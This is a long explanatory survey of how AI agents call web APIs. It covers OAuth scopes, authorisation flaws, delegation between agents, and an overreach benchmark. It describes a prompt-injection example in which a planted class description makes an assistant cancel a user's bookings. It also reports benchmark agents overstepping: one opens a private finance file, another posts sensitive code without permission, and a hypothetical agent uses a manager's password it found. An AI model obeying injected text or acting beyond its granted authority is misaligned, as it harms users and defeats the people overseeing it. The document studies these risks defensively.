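# Security of AI agents that call web APIs: permissions, limits on testing, and audit

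## How an agent calls a web API, and three meanings of scope

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again. Many of these actions are requests to web APIs (application programming interfaces), through which one program reads or changes another program's data. When someone asks an agent to move an appointment or close a support ticket, the agent usually does so by sending a few of these requests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025, updated March 2026) describes an API as a collection of commands that operate on data or objects and so define how two pieces of software communicate.

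Agents use APIs in two roles. An assistant acts for a user, using access the user has granted. A tester looks for security flaws with permission from the API's owner. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Both roles raise much the same practical questions: which requests the agent can send, which it should send, and whether anyone can tell afterwards what it did and on whose authority.

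### A fitness studio's API

A hypothetical fitness studio lets members book classes through a web API. Each request must carry an access token, a credential that the API checks before it does anything. The studio issues its tokens under OAuth, the common standard for letting an application act on a user's account. Each token has one or more OAuth scopes, which are labels that name the types of operation the token permits.

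| Operation | Effect | OAuth scope it needs |
|---|---|---|
| GET /classes | lists the timetable | classes.read |
| GET /bookings | lists the caller's bookings | bookings.read |
| POST /bookings | makes a booking | bookings.write |
| DELETE /bookings/{id} | cancels the booking with that number | bookings.write |
| GET /members/{id} | shows a member's record | members.read |

The studio holds 200 bookings, numbered from 1 to 200. The user owns two of them: number 61, a spinning class on Tuesday, and number 87, yoga on Thursday. (The studio is invented; a real gym-booking case comes up among the incident reports.)

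The design follows REST, a style in which a few standard HTTP methods act on named resources. GET reads, POST creates, DELETE removes, and the part in braces stands for the number of one record. Chandramouli and Butcher want owners to write their protection rules in the same grammar, with resources as the nouns and operations as the verbs. This grammar suits a rule such as "this token may delete bookings" better than it suits a user's actual wishes.

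### One request from start to finish

*A Framework for Testing and Adapting REST APIs as LLM Tools* (Bandlamudi, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) describes the path that a user's instruction, such as "Cancel my Thursday class", takes. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, puts the instruction into a prompt. The model also has descriptions of the tools it may use. If it needs one, it replies with a tool call, which is a structured object, typically in JSON, that gives the name of a function and its parameters. At this point the harness has not yet sent a request to the API.

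The model does not yet have the number of the Thursday booking, so its first tool call requests the list. The harness turns the call into an HTTP request, GET /bookings, and attaches the user's token. The API reads the token, finds bookings.read on it, and returns bookings 61 and 87. The harness passes that response to the model as text. The model selects booking 87 and makes a second tool call, which the harness sends as DELETE /bookings/87 with the same token. The API should now check that the token carries bookings.write and that booking 87 belongs to the member who granted the token. If both are true, it deletes the booking and returns a success code, and the model outputs a message to the user confirming the cancellation.

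In Bandlamudi and colleagues' IBM Research framework, the tool takes its credentials from a configuration file, so the model does not need to receive them. This is sensible, because a model cannot leak a token it never received. But the harness will attach the same token to whichever call the model makes, and no step on this path compares the call with what the user typed. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) write that the model only proposes an action, and the surrounding system still has to decide whether to allow it.

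Developers rarely write the tools by hand. Most REST APIs come with an OpenAPI description, a machine-readable file that lists every operation with its parameters and possible responses. Bandlamudi and colleagues generate one tool from each operation, taking the tool's name from the operation's identifier and its explanation from the descriptive text in the file. The same procedure would produce five tools from the studio's API. One of them would fetch members' records, which no booking task requires, and it would remain available to the model until somebody removed it.

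Tests by Bandlamudi and colleagues also show how a call can go wrong without an attacker. They built tools for 88 operations from three business applications and ran 629 instructions through agents based on two models. Agents using Mistral-Large finished 53% of the test cases without any error, and those using Llama-3.1-405B finished 35%. Most of the errors were parameters with the wrong type or value. Both models are old now and current ones very probably do better, so the kinds of error are more useful than the rates. A wrong value in a parameter that identifies a record can direct the call to somebody else's record. The researchers also give an example of choosing the wrong tool, in which a user asks about certain notes and the agent calls the operation for updating a note instead of the one for reading them. Access was refused in only about 1% of cases, but the researchers had supplied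 working credentials, so that figure doesn't show whether the permissions fitted the tasks.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format that lets a server offer tools to any harness that supports it, so developers don't have to write a separate connection for every pairing of agent and service. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share that take actions.

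Some APIs, including several involved in the incidents, use GraphQL instead of REST. A GraphQL client typically sends every query to a single address, and each query lists the objects and fields to return. As with REST, the owner has to decide who may perform which operation on which record.

### What the API checks

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation determines whether that caller may perform the requested action. Surapani and colleagues keep the two apart because they fail differently. An agent can prove its identity and still lack the authority for a particular action. Ordinary tokens weaken authentication because they are bearer tokens, which means that anyone who holds one can use it.

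Two levels of authorisation matter here. A function-level check determines whether the caller may use an operation at all, and an object-level check determines whether the caller may use it on a particular record. At the studio, a token without bookings.write should fail the function-level check on every cancellation. A token with bookings.write should pass that check but fail the object-level check for 198 of the 200 bookings.

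When an API omits that last check, or gets it wrong, it has an object-level authorisation flaw. *OpenAPI Specification Extended Security Scheme* (2022) gives two names for this flaw in the security literature, broken object level authorization (the term in the widely used OWASP list of API risks) and insecure direct object reference. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued the advisory *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse* (2023) jointly with the US National Security Agency and the Australian Cyber Security Centre. It uses "object-level" only for cases in which a user can modify or delete a record, and "horizontal" for cases in which a user can read the data of another user with the same privileges. Here, "object-level" covers both.

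The flaw is common and can have very large effects. CISA lists a 2019 breach at a US financial firm that exposed more than 800 million files, including bank statements and mortgage documents. Explanations for why the flaw persists differ. *OpenAPI Specification Extended Security Scheme* attributes it to sloppy programming, and names as a common design fault the use of plain numbers to identify records, as the studio does. CISA instead says that each application has its own rules about who may access what, so no standard library can supply the check. Chandramouli and Butcher add that the authorisation system has to keep up as users create, delete and share records, and that a developer who does write a check may still test the wrong user, permission or record.

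The second account seems more useful for agents, because an agent adds another identity that a service can get wrong. Chandramouli and Butcher ask every service to authorise both the software that sends a request and the end user behind it. If the studio's API identifies the assistant's software but not the member it is working for, the API cannot check whether that member owns booking 87.

An API can correctly check that a caller may read a record and still return more of it than the caller should see. A member's record might contain a phone number that the front desk needs and a medical note that it doesn't. Chandramouli and Butcher point out that individual fields often need their own authorisation rules. Refusals can also leak information. If the API returns "permission denied" for a record that exists and "not found" for one that doesn't, a caller can work out which records exist without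 opening any.

### Three limits that share a name

People who work on these systems use "scope" for at least three different limits, and treating them as one causes a lot of confusion.

The first is credential reach, which is every request the API would accept with the credentials the agent holds or can find. A token's OAuth scopes only partly determine it. With the same bookings.write token, the assistant can cancel two bookings if the studio's object-level check works and 200 if the check is missing. Credential reach also includes requests the API would accept with a manager's password stored in a file the agent can open, even if nobody meant the agent to have that password.

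Task authority is what the principal's instruction allows the agent to do. "Cancel my Thursday class" allows one cancellation. It presumably also allows the agent to look up the user's bookings, since the task is impossible otherwise, but not to book a replacement class. The limits of task authority are imprecise, and they are set mainly by an instruction in ordinary language that the API never receives.

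Engagement scope limits testers to the hosts, accounts, methods and times that an API's owner has agreed to. The studio might agree to tests on a separate copy of its API, on weekday nights, using two accounts made for the purpose. This limit is legal as well as technical, and CISA advises organisations to consult their lawyers, as appropriate, about which systems a penetration test (an authorised simulated attack) may include.

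An agent can exceed any one of these limits while staying within another. If the assistant also cancels the Tuesday spinning class, perhaps because it has inferred that the user is ill, it stays within its credential reach but exceeds its task authority. The API accepts the request because the token is valid and the booking is the user's own. If the token carries only bookings.read, the API rejects the request to cancel booking 87, even though the user wanted that cancellation. The rejection does no harm in itself, but if the agent then searches for a stronger credential and uses the manager's password, the cancellation succeeds by means the user never allowed.

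When agents are used for testing, the three scopes can differ in other ways. A token for a test account may also work on the studio's live system, so a request to that system would be within the agent's credential reach but outside the engagement scope. Conversely, the agreement may cover members' records while the test token lacks members.read. The API then refuses a request that its owner had approved, and the refusal is a valid test result. The agent's instructions can also differ from the agreement. If a security firm tells its agent to test the studio's payment company, which has not agreed to any testing, the agent is within its task authority but outside the engagement scope. If the firm limits the agent to bookings and it goes on to examine members' records, it exceeds its task authority even though the studio had agreed to have those records tested.

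Over-privilege is credential reach wider than the task needs. The assistant with bookings.write is over-privileged even on a sound API, because it can cancel more bookings than the task requires and can make new ones. An auditor could find this before the agent has done anything. Overreach is an action outside the task authority or the engagement scope, whether or not it causes harm.

Whether a request counts as overreach depends on the agent's role. An assistant that uses one member's token to request another member's booking is overreaching, but a tester comparing two agreed test accounts is doing its job when it makes the same kind of request. The two HTTP requests could be identical and could not then be told apart in the API's own logs.

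### The confused deputy and prompt injection

The agent can also go wrong because someone else leads it to. In computer security, a program is called a confused deputy when someone without its authority leads it to use that authority. The term is much older than language models.

The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on its own use, so the staff had given it permission to write files in its home directory, where the company's billing file was stored. One user named the billing file to receive the debugging output. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system allowed the write, and the billing information was lost.

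Hardy finds that none of the obvious repairs works. The compiler cannot refuse all files in other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. It cannot keep a list of sensitive files, because the list changes. He concludes that the compiler held authority from two sources, its user and its own permission, and could not state which it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a command that let a program select one of its two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it, so a user who has no such reference to the billing file cannot direct anyone else's program to write to it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later gave what they describe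 as the first formal characterisation, for programs in a programming language, of what it means to be free of such attacks.

An agent is in the compiler's position, with the added difficulty that it acts on its principal's authority while reading text from many people who have none. Prompt injection is text in the agent's data that the agent treats as an instruction. Suppose a class description on the studio's timetable includes a line telling assistants to cancel the reader's other bookings. The assistant calls GET /classes for a legitimate reason, the line arrives with the rest of the response, and the model takes it for part of its task. The harness sends the cancellations with the user's token. The API correctly makes every check it is supposed to make. It authenticates the token, finds bookings.write, confirms that the bookings belong to the user, and deletes them.

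Surapani and colleagues therefore class prompt injection as a way to bypass authorisation, a variant of the confused deputy in which untrusted content leads the agent to act with the user's authority. They observe that an API is both something the agent needs permission to use and a source of text that may steer it. An email inbox is the clearest example, because the user grants access to it but strangers write its contents. The comparison with Hardy's compiler seems right to me as far as it goes, but his fixes only partly apply here.

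The people who wrote the compiler knew which purpose each of its files served, and could in principle have specified this in code. But a model receives the user's instruction and the class description as one stretch of text. To declare whose authority it is using to cancel, it would first have to identify which of the two prompted the cancellation. Testing agents face the same risk because they read responses from systems they have no reason to trust.

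Evidence on how well the three limits hold comes from formal analysis of permissions, controlled experiments, field trials on live APIs, incident reports and observation of agents already in use.

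## Formal analysis: what an API permission can and cannot express

Formal analysis treats a permission as a set of requests and works out what follows from that. It doesn't require running an agent, so its results hold whichever model makes the calls. For most agents the permission is an OAuth token, and some of the token's limits come from how the agent obtains it.

### From consent to token

OAuth involves four parties. At the fitness studio, the member owns the bookings, the assistant's harness is the client that requests access to them, an authorisation server issues tokens once the member agrees, and the API accepts or rejects those tokens. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the protocol's 28 July 2026 revision, specifies this exchange for agents.

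1. The harness sends a request without a token. The API refuses it with status code 401 and should list the scopes that the request needs.
2. The harness looks up the studio's authorisation server and opens its consent page in the member's browser, passing on the list of scopes.
3. The member agrees, and the authorisation server sends the browser back to the harness with a code.
4. The harness trades the code for an access token. It must also present a secret that it created before opening the browser, so a thief who intercepts the code cannot use it.
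5. The harness repeats its request with the token attached. The API checks that the token is valid, that the authorisation server issued it for this API, and that it carries the right scopes.

The member makes one decision here, before the agent has chosen most of its calls. The consent page would show the same request to let the assistant manage bookings whether the member's instruction was "Cancel my Thursday class" or "Book me into something every day next month". Surapani and colleagues cite an earlier formal analysis which found that OAuth's guarantees hold only under a precise model of the attacker and a careful separation of roles. Even then, the guarantees cover who obtains a token, not whether a later call fits what the member asked for.

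### A scope names an operation but no record

Let M(s) be the set of operations that a scope s permits. A grant F is a set of scopes, and A(F) is the union of M(s) over all scopes s in F. If a task needs the set of operations T, the grant is sufficient when A(F) contains all of T. Least privilege means choosing the sufficient grant with the smallest A(F), and over-privilege is the set of operations in A(F) that are not in T.

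To cancel the Thursday class, the assistant needs GET /bookings and DELETE /bookings/{id}. The scopes bookings.read and bookings.write permit both, plus POST /bookings, which the task doesn't need. The studio could fix that by splitting bookings.write into separate scopes for making and cancelling bookings. A(F) would then equal T, so the assistant would have least privilege by the definition.

Counting individual requests gives a less comfortable answer.

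| Cancellation requests at the studio | Number |
|---|---|
| The task needs | 1 |
| The assistant can send, with a token that permits cancelling | 200 |
| An API with a working object-level check accepts | 2 |
| An API without that check accepts | 200 |

Splitting the scope doesn't change any of these numbers, because a scope specifies which operation is allowed but not which record it can act on. The API's ownership check has to restrict the records, and it cannot protect the member's own spinning class.

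In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the argument in general terms. They call the tool an operator and its arguments operands, and point out that OAuth scopes govern only operators. If a user wants an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, the bank can check only whether the agent may make transfers. It can't check whether the user approved the amount, the recipient, or more than one transfer.

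Finer scopes can narrow a permission, but they cannot always limit it to what the user asked for. The studio would need one scope per booking, which means 200 today and another whenever somebody books. That is clumsy but possible, because a cancellation has only one argument. A bank with 50 payees and 500 bands of amounts would need 25,000 scopes for transfers alone, and each band would still allow amounts the user never asked for. Sharma and colleagues add a case that no list of scopes can cover, in which a user asks the agent to pay a quarter of a Citibank balance from another account. If the balance turns out to be $400, the only correct payment is $100, but nobody knows the balance or the payment when the user gives consent.

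Their conclusion that the problem is the structure of scopes, not their size, seems right for values that the agent computes during the task. It is less convincing for the Thursday class, because the assistant could list the bookings with a read-only token, find number 87, and only then request permission to cancel that one record. The user would have to consent a second time, however, and Sharma and colleagues expect users who face many such prompts to switch on automatic approval, which would remove the protection.

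A spending limit doesn't solve the problem either. An administrator might usefully cap every agent at $500 per payment, but a user who asks for a $100 payment has not authorised one of $499. Sharma and colleagues distinguish access control, which sets boundaries for all tasks, from authorisation, which concerns what one user has delegated for one task.

### Permissions that nobody can rank

Scopes can restrict an agent to particular operations, but even then there may be no single least-privileged grant. Suppose the studio had never created bookings.read, and an assistant needs only GET /bookings. It could use either a scope for listing, making and cancelling bookings, or a read-only scope for the timetable, bookings and members' records. Each scope permits three operations, and neither contains the other. The first would let the assistant cancel a booking, while the second would let it read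 a medical note. Which scope grants less privilege depends on which of these harms worries the studio more.

Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, measured how often this happens in real catalogues. For each method of its APIs, Google publishes a list of scopes, any one of which is enough to call the method. Xu downloaded the lists for 517 APIs, with 23,852 methods in total, and found that 46.0% of the methods that need a scope list more than one. The study counts one grant as smaller than another only if the larger grant permits everything the smaller one does, and more. A program then enumerated every minimal sufficient grant for each task, without using a language model.

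There is no public record of which tasks agents perform, so Xu generated tasks from the catalogues. A typical Google task consisted of all the methods of one resource. Of 2,822 such tasks, 3.2% had two or more minimal grants that nobody could rank. Random combinations of methods gave rates between 3.4% and 4.0%. On Microsoft Graph, the API for Microsoft 365 data, the rate was about ten times as high, at 29.8% of 493 tasks for agents acting for a work user and 30.7% of 450 tasks for software acting on its own account. The rate for personal accounts was 33.3%, but that group had only 24 tasks.

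One of Xu's examples is reading the metadata of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. The `bigquery` scope permits 286 methods across 10 services, and Xu classes 144 of them as changing something. The alternative, `cloud-platform.read-only`, permits 565 methods across 27 services, and Xu classes 61 as changes. Xu infers changes mainly from the HTTP method, which probably overcounts them and may explain why a read-only scope has any. An owner would prefer `bigquery` to limit leaks and `cloud-platform.read-only` to limit damage.

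Google's rate is low enough that software that selects scopes automatically will usually find a single right answer. On Microsoft Graph, it will need a tie-break for nearly a third of tasks like Xu's. MiniScope, for example, minimises a cost function, and according to Xu, its paper doesn't discuss whether the optimum is unique. A ranking scale can also hide the choice. Microsoft gives nearly every permission a privilege level from 1 to 4. Two permissions that would each suffice for listing and creating OAuth grants are both at level 4, although one reaches 355 endpoints and the other 11. In the two large groups of Graph tasks, 67.4% and 74.4% of the pairs of permissions that cannot be ranked had equal levels. So did about 61% of the pairs that can be ranked, so much of the problem is that four levels are too few.

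Xu also gave six frontier models lists that mixed minimal grants with larger ones and told them to choose the grant adding the least authority. They chose a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions, they chose a grant that another option on the list matched or beat on all four of Xu's measures (operations, changes, services reached and administrative functions). A benchmark that records only whether the chosen grant was minimal would score nearly all of these choices as correct. Choosing from a list is easier than writing a request for scopes, so these figures don't show how often a working agent would ask for too much.

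Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. This makes sense for an administrator making a one-off decision, but it gives a user in the middle of a task another prompt to answer. A standing rule such as "prefer the grant that changes less" would probably work better in that case. An API's owner can also remove the problem by adding a scope between the two, such as bookings.read in the studio's case.

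The OpenAPI files from which developers generate tools are little help here. Xu tried 1,500 tasks from 1,263 of these files and found no competing minima, because their security field mostly records how a caller authenticates, not how much authority the caller has.

### Narrower tokens

Several OAuth extensions limit what a token can do, where it can be used, or who can use it. RFC 9396, Rich Authorization Requests, comes closest to letting a permission specify a single record. Instead of the label bookings.write, the client can request a structured permission that gives the action as "cancel" and the booking as 87. If the studio's API enforces those details, it will accept only one cancellation instead of the 200 it might otherwise have accepted, even if its ownership check is missing. However, the developers who forgot the ownership check would have to write the code that enforces these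 details. Sharma and colleagues object that every call would need a separate permission, which would bring back the stream of prompts. Surapani and colleagues add that the standard provides no shared vocabulary for tasks and no way to translate a user's sentence into such a vocabulary.

A resource-bound token works at only one service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires clients to name the server for which they want a token, and requires servers to reject tokens issued for any other server. This stops a dishonest server from using a token it receives at another service. MCP's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server to pass the client's token on to an API that it calls. The server must obtain a separate token for that API. The binding works only if the authorisation server supports it, and it does not limit what the token permits at the intended service.

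Sender-bound tokens protect against theft because the client must prove that it controls a secret key, and a stolen token is useless without that key. They do not protect against prompt injection, since the harness would also use the key for an injected call.

MCP's scope rules are intended to start clients with few permissions. If a token lacks a scope, the server should return status code 403 and list the scopes the operation needs. The client can then ask the user for a wider token, and should request both the new scopes and those it requested before. At the studio, an assistant might start with classes.read, add bookings.read to find the class and bookings.write to cancel it, and end with a token that carries all three. The specification recommends this to avoid losing permissions that other operations need, but the procedure only adds scopes. After cancelling the class, the assistant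 keeps the power to cancel until the token expires.

Xu's data suggest that accumulating scopes step by step adds little authority beyond the minimum for the whole workflow. In 23,448 synthetic workflows on Google's APIs, a program that took the narrowest sufficient scope at each step ended with that minimum at least 98.8% of the time. But because the comparison covers the workflow as a whole, it doesn't count authority that remains after the step that needed it.

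The initial set of scopes is a weaker point. If a server doesn't list the scopes it needs when it first refuses a request, the client should ask for every scope in the server's published list. Under the specification, that list is meant to include only the minimum for basic use. If someone carelessly published all five of the studio's scopes there, the client would request all five.

Most of these rules are older than the July revision. According to the Model Context Protocol (2025) change logs, the June 2025 revision introduced the requirement to name the target server, and the November 2025 revision added the step-by-step widening of scopes. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements in the July revision, including a stricter check on which authorisation server sent a response, and finds no fundamentally new concept among them. Authorisation remains optional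 in MCP, and servers that run as local programs take their credentials from the environment instead.

These documents do not all have the same standing. The table gives their status on 16 August 2026, according to Surapani and colleagues.

| Status | Documents |
|---|---|
| Published IETF standards | OAuth 2.0 (RFC 6749), token exchange (RFC 8693), resource indicators (RFC 8707), rich authorization requests (RFC 9396) |
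| IETF working-group drafts | OAuth 2.1; WIMSE, on identity for running software |
| Individual IETF draft without working-group backing | AI Agent Authentication and Authorization (AIMS), version of July 2026 |
| Project specification | MCP, revision of 28 July 2026 |
| Early project drafts | MCP-I; agent-identity work at the Decentralized Identity Foundation |
| Concept paper | NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, 2026 |

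MCP builds on OAuth 2.1, which is still a draft. OpenID Connect, the established way to tell an application who has logged in, doesn't authorise any particular action by an agent. AIMS is the broadest of the documents written for agents, but no working group has adopted it. The NIST paper lists authentication, non-repudiation (evidence that stops someone from denying an action) and governance as gaps, but sets no standard for closing them.

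### Authority over two hops

Agents increasingly hand work to other agents, and then the question is how much authority travels with the work. Attenuation means that nobody in the chain passes on more than they received. Suppose the member instructs the assistant, which passes the cancellation to a specialised booking agent. Three sets describe the authority at each point:

- A₀, the member's own: view her record, list her bookings, make new ones, cancel bookings 61 and 87.
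- A₁, the assistant's for this task: list her bookings, cancel booking 87.
- A₂, the booking agent's: cancel booking 87, once, within ten minutes.

Each set lies inside the one before it (A₂ ⊆ A₁ ⊆ A₀). If the assistant forwards its OAuth token, the booking agent can also cancel the spinning class and make new bookings. The result is worse if the booking agent uses its own credential that works for every member. It then has more authority than the member, and can cancel 200 bookings when its instruction concerns only one.

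Some kinds of token make attenuation automatic. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add conditions to it, but nobody can remove them. If C is the new condition, the next agent receives A ∩ C, which cannot be larger than A. Surapani and colleagues therefore rate capability systems, the family that includes macaroons, as complete on attenuation within their own scope, and give OAuth no credit for it. The guarantee still depends on the API having a rule to interpret the condition, so a condition that limits a token to booking 87 is useless on a server without such a rule.

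Token exchange, defined in RFC 8693, lets an agent trade its token for a new one that can name the member as the subject and the agent as the actor, the party now acting for her. Actor claims can be nested, so the token could show that the booking agent acts for the assistant, which acts for the member. Such a claim can also go into an audit log. Of these actors, however, the API must consider only the current one when it decides on access, and earlier ones are only informational. An exchange also does not guarantee a narrower token, because the authorisation server decides what the new token permits.

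Surapani and colleagues propose seven requirements for the whole chain, R1 to R7, and don't claim that the list is complete. They also rate several existing arrangements against the requirements. The last column gives their rating of an MCP server that uses OAuth 2.1 within one organisation.

| Requirement | At the studio | MCP with OAuth 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| R1 Attributability | The API can trace the cancellation to the member, not just to the booking agent | Partial |
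| R2 Explicit delegation | The permission names the booking, the action and the time limit | Substantial |
| R3 Attenuation | The booking agent receives no more than the assistant had | None |
| R4 Limits on aggregation | The agents cannot combine permitted reads to learn what the task doesn't need | None |
| R5 Temporal validity | Authority ends with the task, or when the member changes her mind | Substantial |
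| R6 Runtime enforcement | Code outside the model can stop the call before the harness sends it | Substantial |
| R7 Tamper-resistant audit | The agents cannot alter the record of what they did | Partial |

The "substantial" grade is generous in places. For R5, tokens expire after a set time, but their expiry isn't tied to the end of the task. For R2, scopes and target servers have a clear structure, but neither describes a task. The ratings are judgements about documented designs, not audited deployments. Two of the researchers made them separately and then reconciled them.

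Surapani and colleagues illustrate all seven with a user who asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday. A main agent delegates to a booking agent, which finds a fare of $847 and calls a payment service. The delegated permission allows up to $1,500 for this destination and date, and R3 forbids the booking agent to exceed that permission. The permission is properly attenuated but would still let the agent pay $1,400 for the $847 seat.

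### Permissions that are harmless apart

R4 is the least developed of the requirements. None of the ten families of mechanism that Surapani and colleagues reviewed rates better than partial on it, because checking each call separately does not reveal the combined effect of several calls. The problem is harder when the permissions belong to different agents. Suppose one of the studio's agents can read members' records and write to a shared support queue, while another can read the queue and send email. Together they can send a medical note to a stranger, though neither can do so alone. Someone reviewing each agent's permissions separately would find nothing wrong.

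Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, sets out a way to search for such combinations before anyone deploys the agents. The method draws a graph with an arrow from one agent to another under two conditions. The first agent must be able to write something that the second can read, or the two must be able to exchange messages. Their permissions must also lie far enough apart in the organisation. Parisel measures the distance between two resources as

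d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth, in the organisation's chart, of the smallest unit containing both, and F is a factor between 1 and 2 for sensitivity. For resources that share only the top of the chart, D is 0 and the distance is F/2. One level further down it falls to F/8. An arrow appears if the greatest distance between the relevant permissions of the two agents reaches a threshold that the organisation chooses.

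The method then follows the arrows to work out each agent's reach, which includes everything the agent can do and everything done by agents it can influence directly or through others. It flags agents that can together reach two areas the organisation wants to keep separate, and approvals that the agents could subvert. In Parisel's worked example, one agent requests the release of a file and a second decides. The first can write to the queue of evidence that the second reads before deciding, so it can influence the decision about its own access. All the permissions involved are ordinary. The greatest distance between what the first agent writes and what the second reads is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22, which just meets the threshold in the example.

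Parisel is clear that an arrow shows a possible flow of data, not an actual one. The method treats every message channel as two-way and influence as passing along the whole chain, so it will presumably raise many false alarms in a company whose agents share a few busy queues. Raising the threshold would remove some of these but could also hide real problems. Distance in the organisation chart does not measure harm, since two agents in the same department may still be able to do serious damage between them. The example is invented, so there is no evidence yet on how the method performs on a real set of permissions.

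### Assumptions about policy and language

All of this work assumes that someone has supplied a correct policy. Xu assumes that the vendors' tables accurately describe what each scope permits. Parisel relies on a security engineer to say which areas must stay separate and which approvals unlock which resources. If the studio's engineer forgets the support queue, the analysis will miss any path through it.

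The harder assumption is that someone can turn the user's instruction into a policy. Sharma and colleagues built a working system, PAuth, on the stated assumptions that the task is unambiguous, the user reviews it carefully, and a language model on the server correctly translates it into the calls to expect. They argue that ambiguity is a separate problem, because OAuth grants an overly broad permission even for a perfectly clear instruction to transfer exactly $100 to Bob. This is a valid criticism of OAuth, but any replacement still has to derive a precise permission from the user's instruction, which can require guesswork. In the flight example, the user asked for the cheapest flight and never mentioned $1,500, so whoever or whatever drew up the permission supplied that figure. Cryptography doesn't help with this step. As Surapani and colleagues note, a signature proves that the holder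 of a key delegated some authority, not that a person intended the particular action that followed.

Sharma and colleagues expect translation errors to be mostly harmless, because the server stops any call that doesn't match the translated task and asks the user about it. This is plausible when the translation leaves out a step, but less reassuring when it names the wrong record. For example, the member may have yoga this Thursday and next, and want to cancel the later class. If "my Thursday class" is translated as booking 87, which is this week's class, the server will accept a call to cancel it without asking her, but will stop and ask about a call to cancel the right one.

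## Controlled experiments: do agents stay within the authority they are given?

Even with a carefully chosen token, the fitness studio's assistant can cancel a class that the member wanted to keep. Whether it does depends on the model and its harness, which formal analysis leaves out. To study this, researchers give agents tasks in sandboxes (here, mock services with invented data) where a forbidden call would succeed, and count the runs in which an agent makes one.

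### A test built from 44 real cases

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built a benchmark called AuthorizationBench from 44 publicly documented cases of agents going beyond an instruction. The cases came from social media, news reports, legal and policy documents, and research papers. For each one the researchers wrote an authorisation contract

A = (I, C, O)

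where I is the principal's instruction, C lists the outcomes that count as completing it, and O lists actions that fall outside it. At the studio, I might be "Cancel my Thursday class", C a cancellation of booking 87, and O a cancellation of booking 61. A run completes the task if it achieves at least one outcome in C, and it overreaches if it includes at least one action in O.

Whether an agent completes its task and whether it stays within its authority are judged separately, so a run can succeed and still overreach. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a compilation error and allows it to consult a forum. The agent finds the correct fix but also posts, without authorisation, a reply containing sensitive code from the user's account.

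The researchers used language models to turn the cases into 44 working tasks and to produce 242 variations with different settings, stakes or pressures. Every task contains some pressure to overreach. The instruction may be vague, an expired instruction may remain in the agent's memory, or the permitted route may take more steps than a forbidden shortcut. In 118 of the 286 tasks, the pressure is malicious, either a direct prompt injection or a forged policy or approval.

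The sandbox doesn't use access controls to block the actions in O, and the permitted route is always feasible. It also doesn't tell the agent when the task is complete, so an agent can finish and then go on to do something it shouldn't. Another model plays the user, answering only when the agent makes contact. It refuses any forbidden action the agent proposes but never volunteers a warning.

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3) at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses. They ran every task once in each of the 24 configurations, for a total of 6,864 runs.

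| | Within authority | Overreach |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 5,118 (74.6%) | 1,209 (17.6%) |
| Task not completed | 431 (6.3%) | 106 (1.5%) |

Agents overreached in 1,315 runs, or 19.2%. The lowest rate was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate also varied by harness, at 13.5% in OpenAI's and 18.9% in Anthropic's, so a rate describes the whole system and not the model alone.

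Agents also overreached in some runs that failed. When a user asked for this quarter's target figure, Gemini 3.8 Flash listed the running processes, searched outside its workspace, and opened a private finance file. It then ran out of steps before completing the task.

A single run in which an agent stays within its authority is weak evidence that it will do so the next time. The researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration, for a total of 720 combinations of task and configuration. In 24.3% of these combinations, the agent overreached in at least one of the three runs.

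Another model judged the runs, and its verdicts on overreach matched a human's in 97 of 100 sampled cases. The list O is probably a larger source of error. An agent that oversteps in a way the researchers didn't anticipate counts as compliant, so the benchmark will miss some overreach even within its own tasks.

### Effort, harm, pressure and asking first

More reasoning made almost no difference overall, with agents overreaching in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. But the effect varied by model. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9% with more effort, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%, and both changes remained statistically significant after Zhang, Li and colleagues corrected for testing four models. A developer would have to test a particular model to know whether more reasoning helps.

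The researchers also compared 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the forbidden action would do direct harm, such as losing money or exposing personal data. Agents overreached in 17.9% of runs when the action would do direct harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't. The difference wasn't significant (p = 0.12), but this doesn't prove that harm is irrelevant, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did overreach less often when harm was at stake. A test that checked only for direct harm would miss many cases, since tasks without it accounted for 481 of the 1,315 runs with overreach.

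In another 87 pairs, one version of the task contained a malicious injection and the other an ordinary pressure. Agents overreached in 17.6% of runs with the injection and 23.5% with the ordinary pressure (p = 0.002). This suggests that an assistant reading only trustworthy data would still overreach. The comparison doesn't show that injection is less dangerous, because the injected texts were fixed, whereas a real attacker can keep rewriting a text until it works. Developers may also have trained these models to recognise injected commands, and that training may not help them resist a convenient shortcut.

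Agents contacted the user before completing the task in 31.8% of runs. They overreached in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the rest. After adjustment for model, harness, effort and domain, the odds of overreach were 40% lower in runs where the agent contacted the user.

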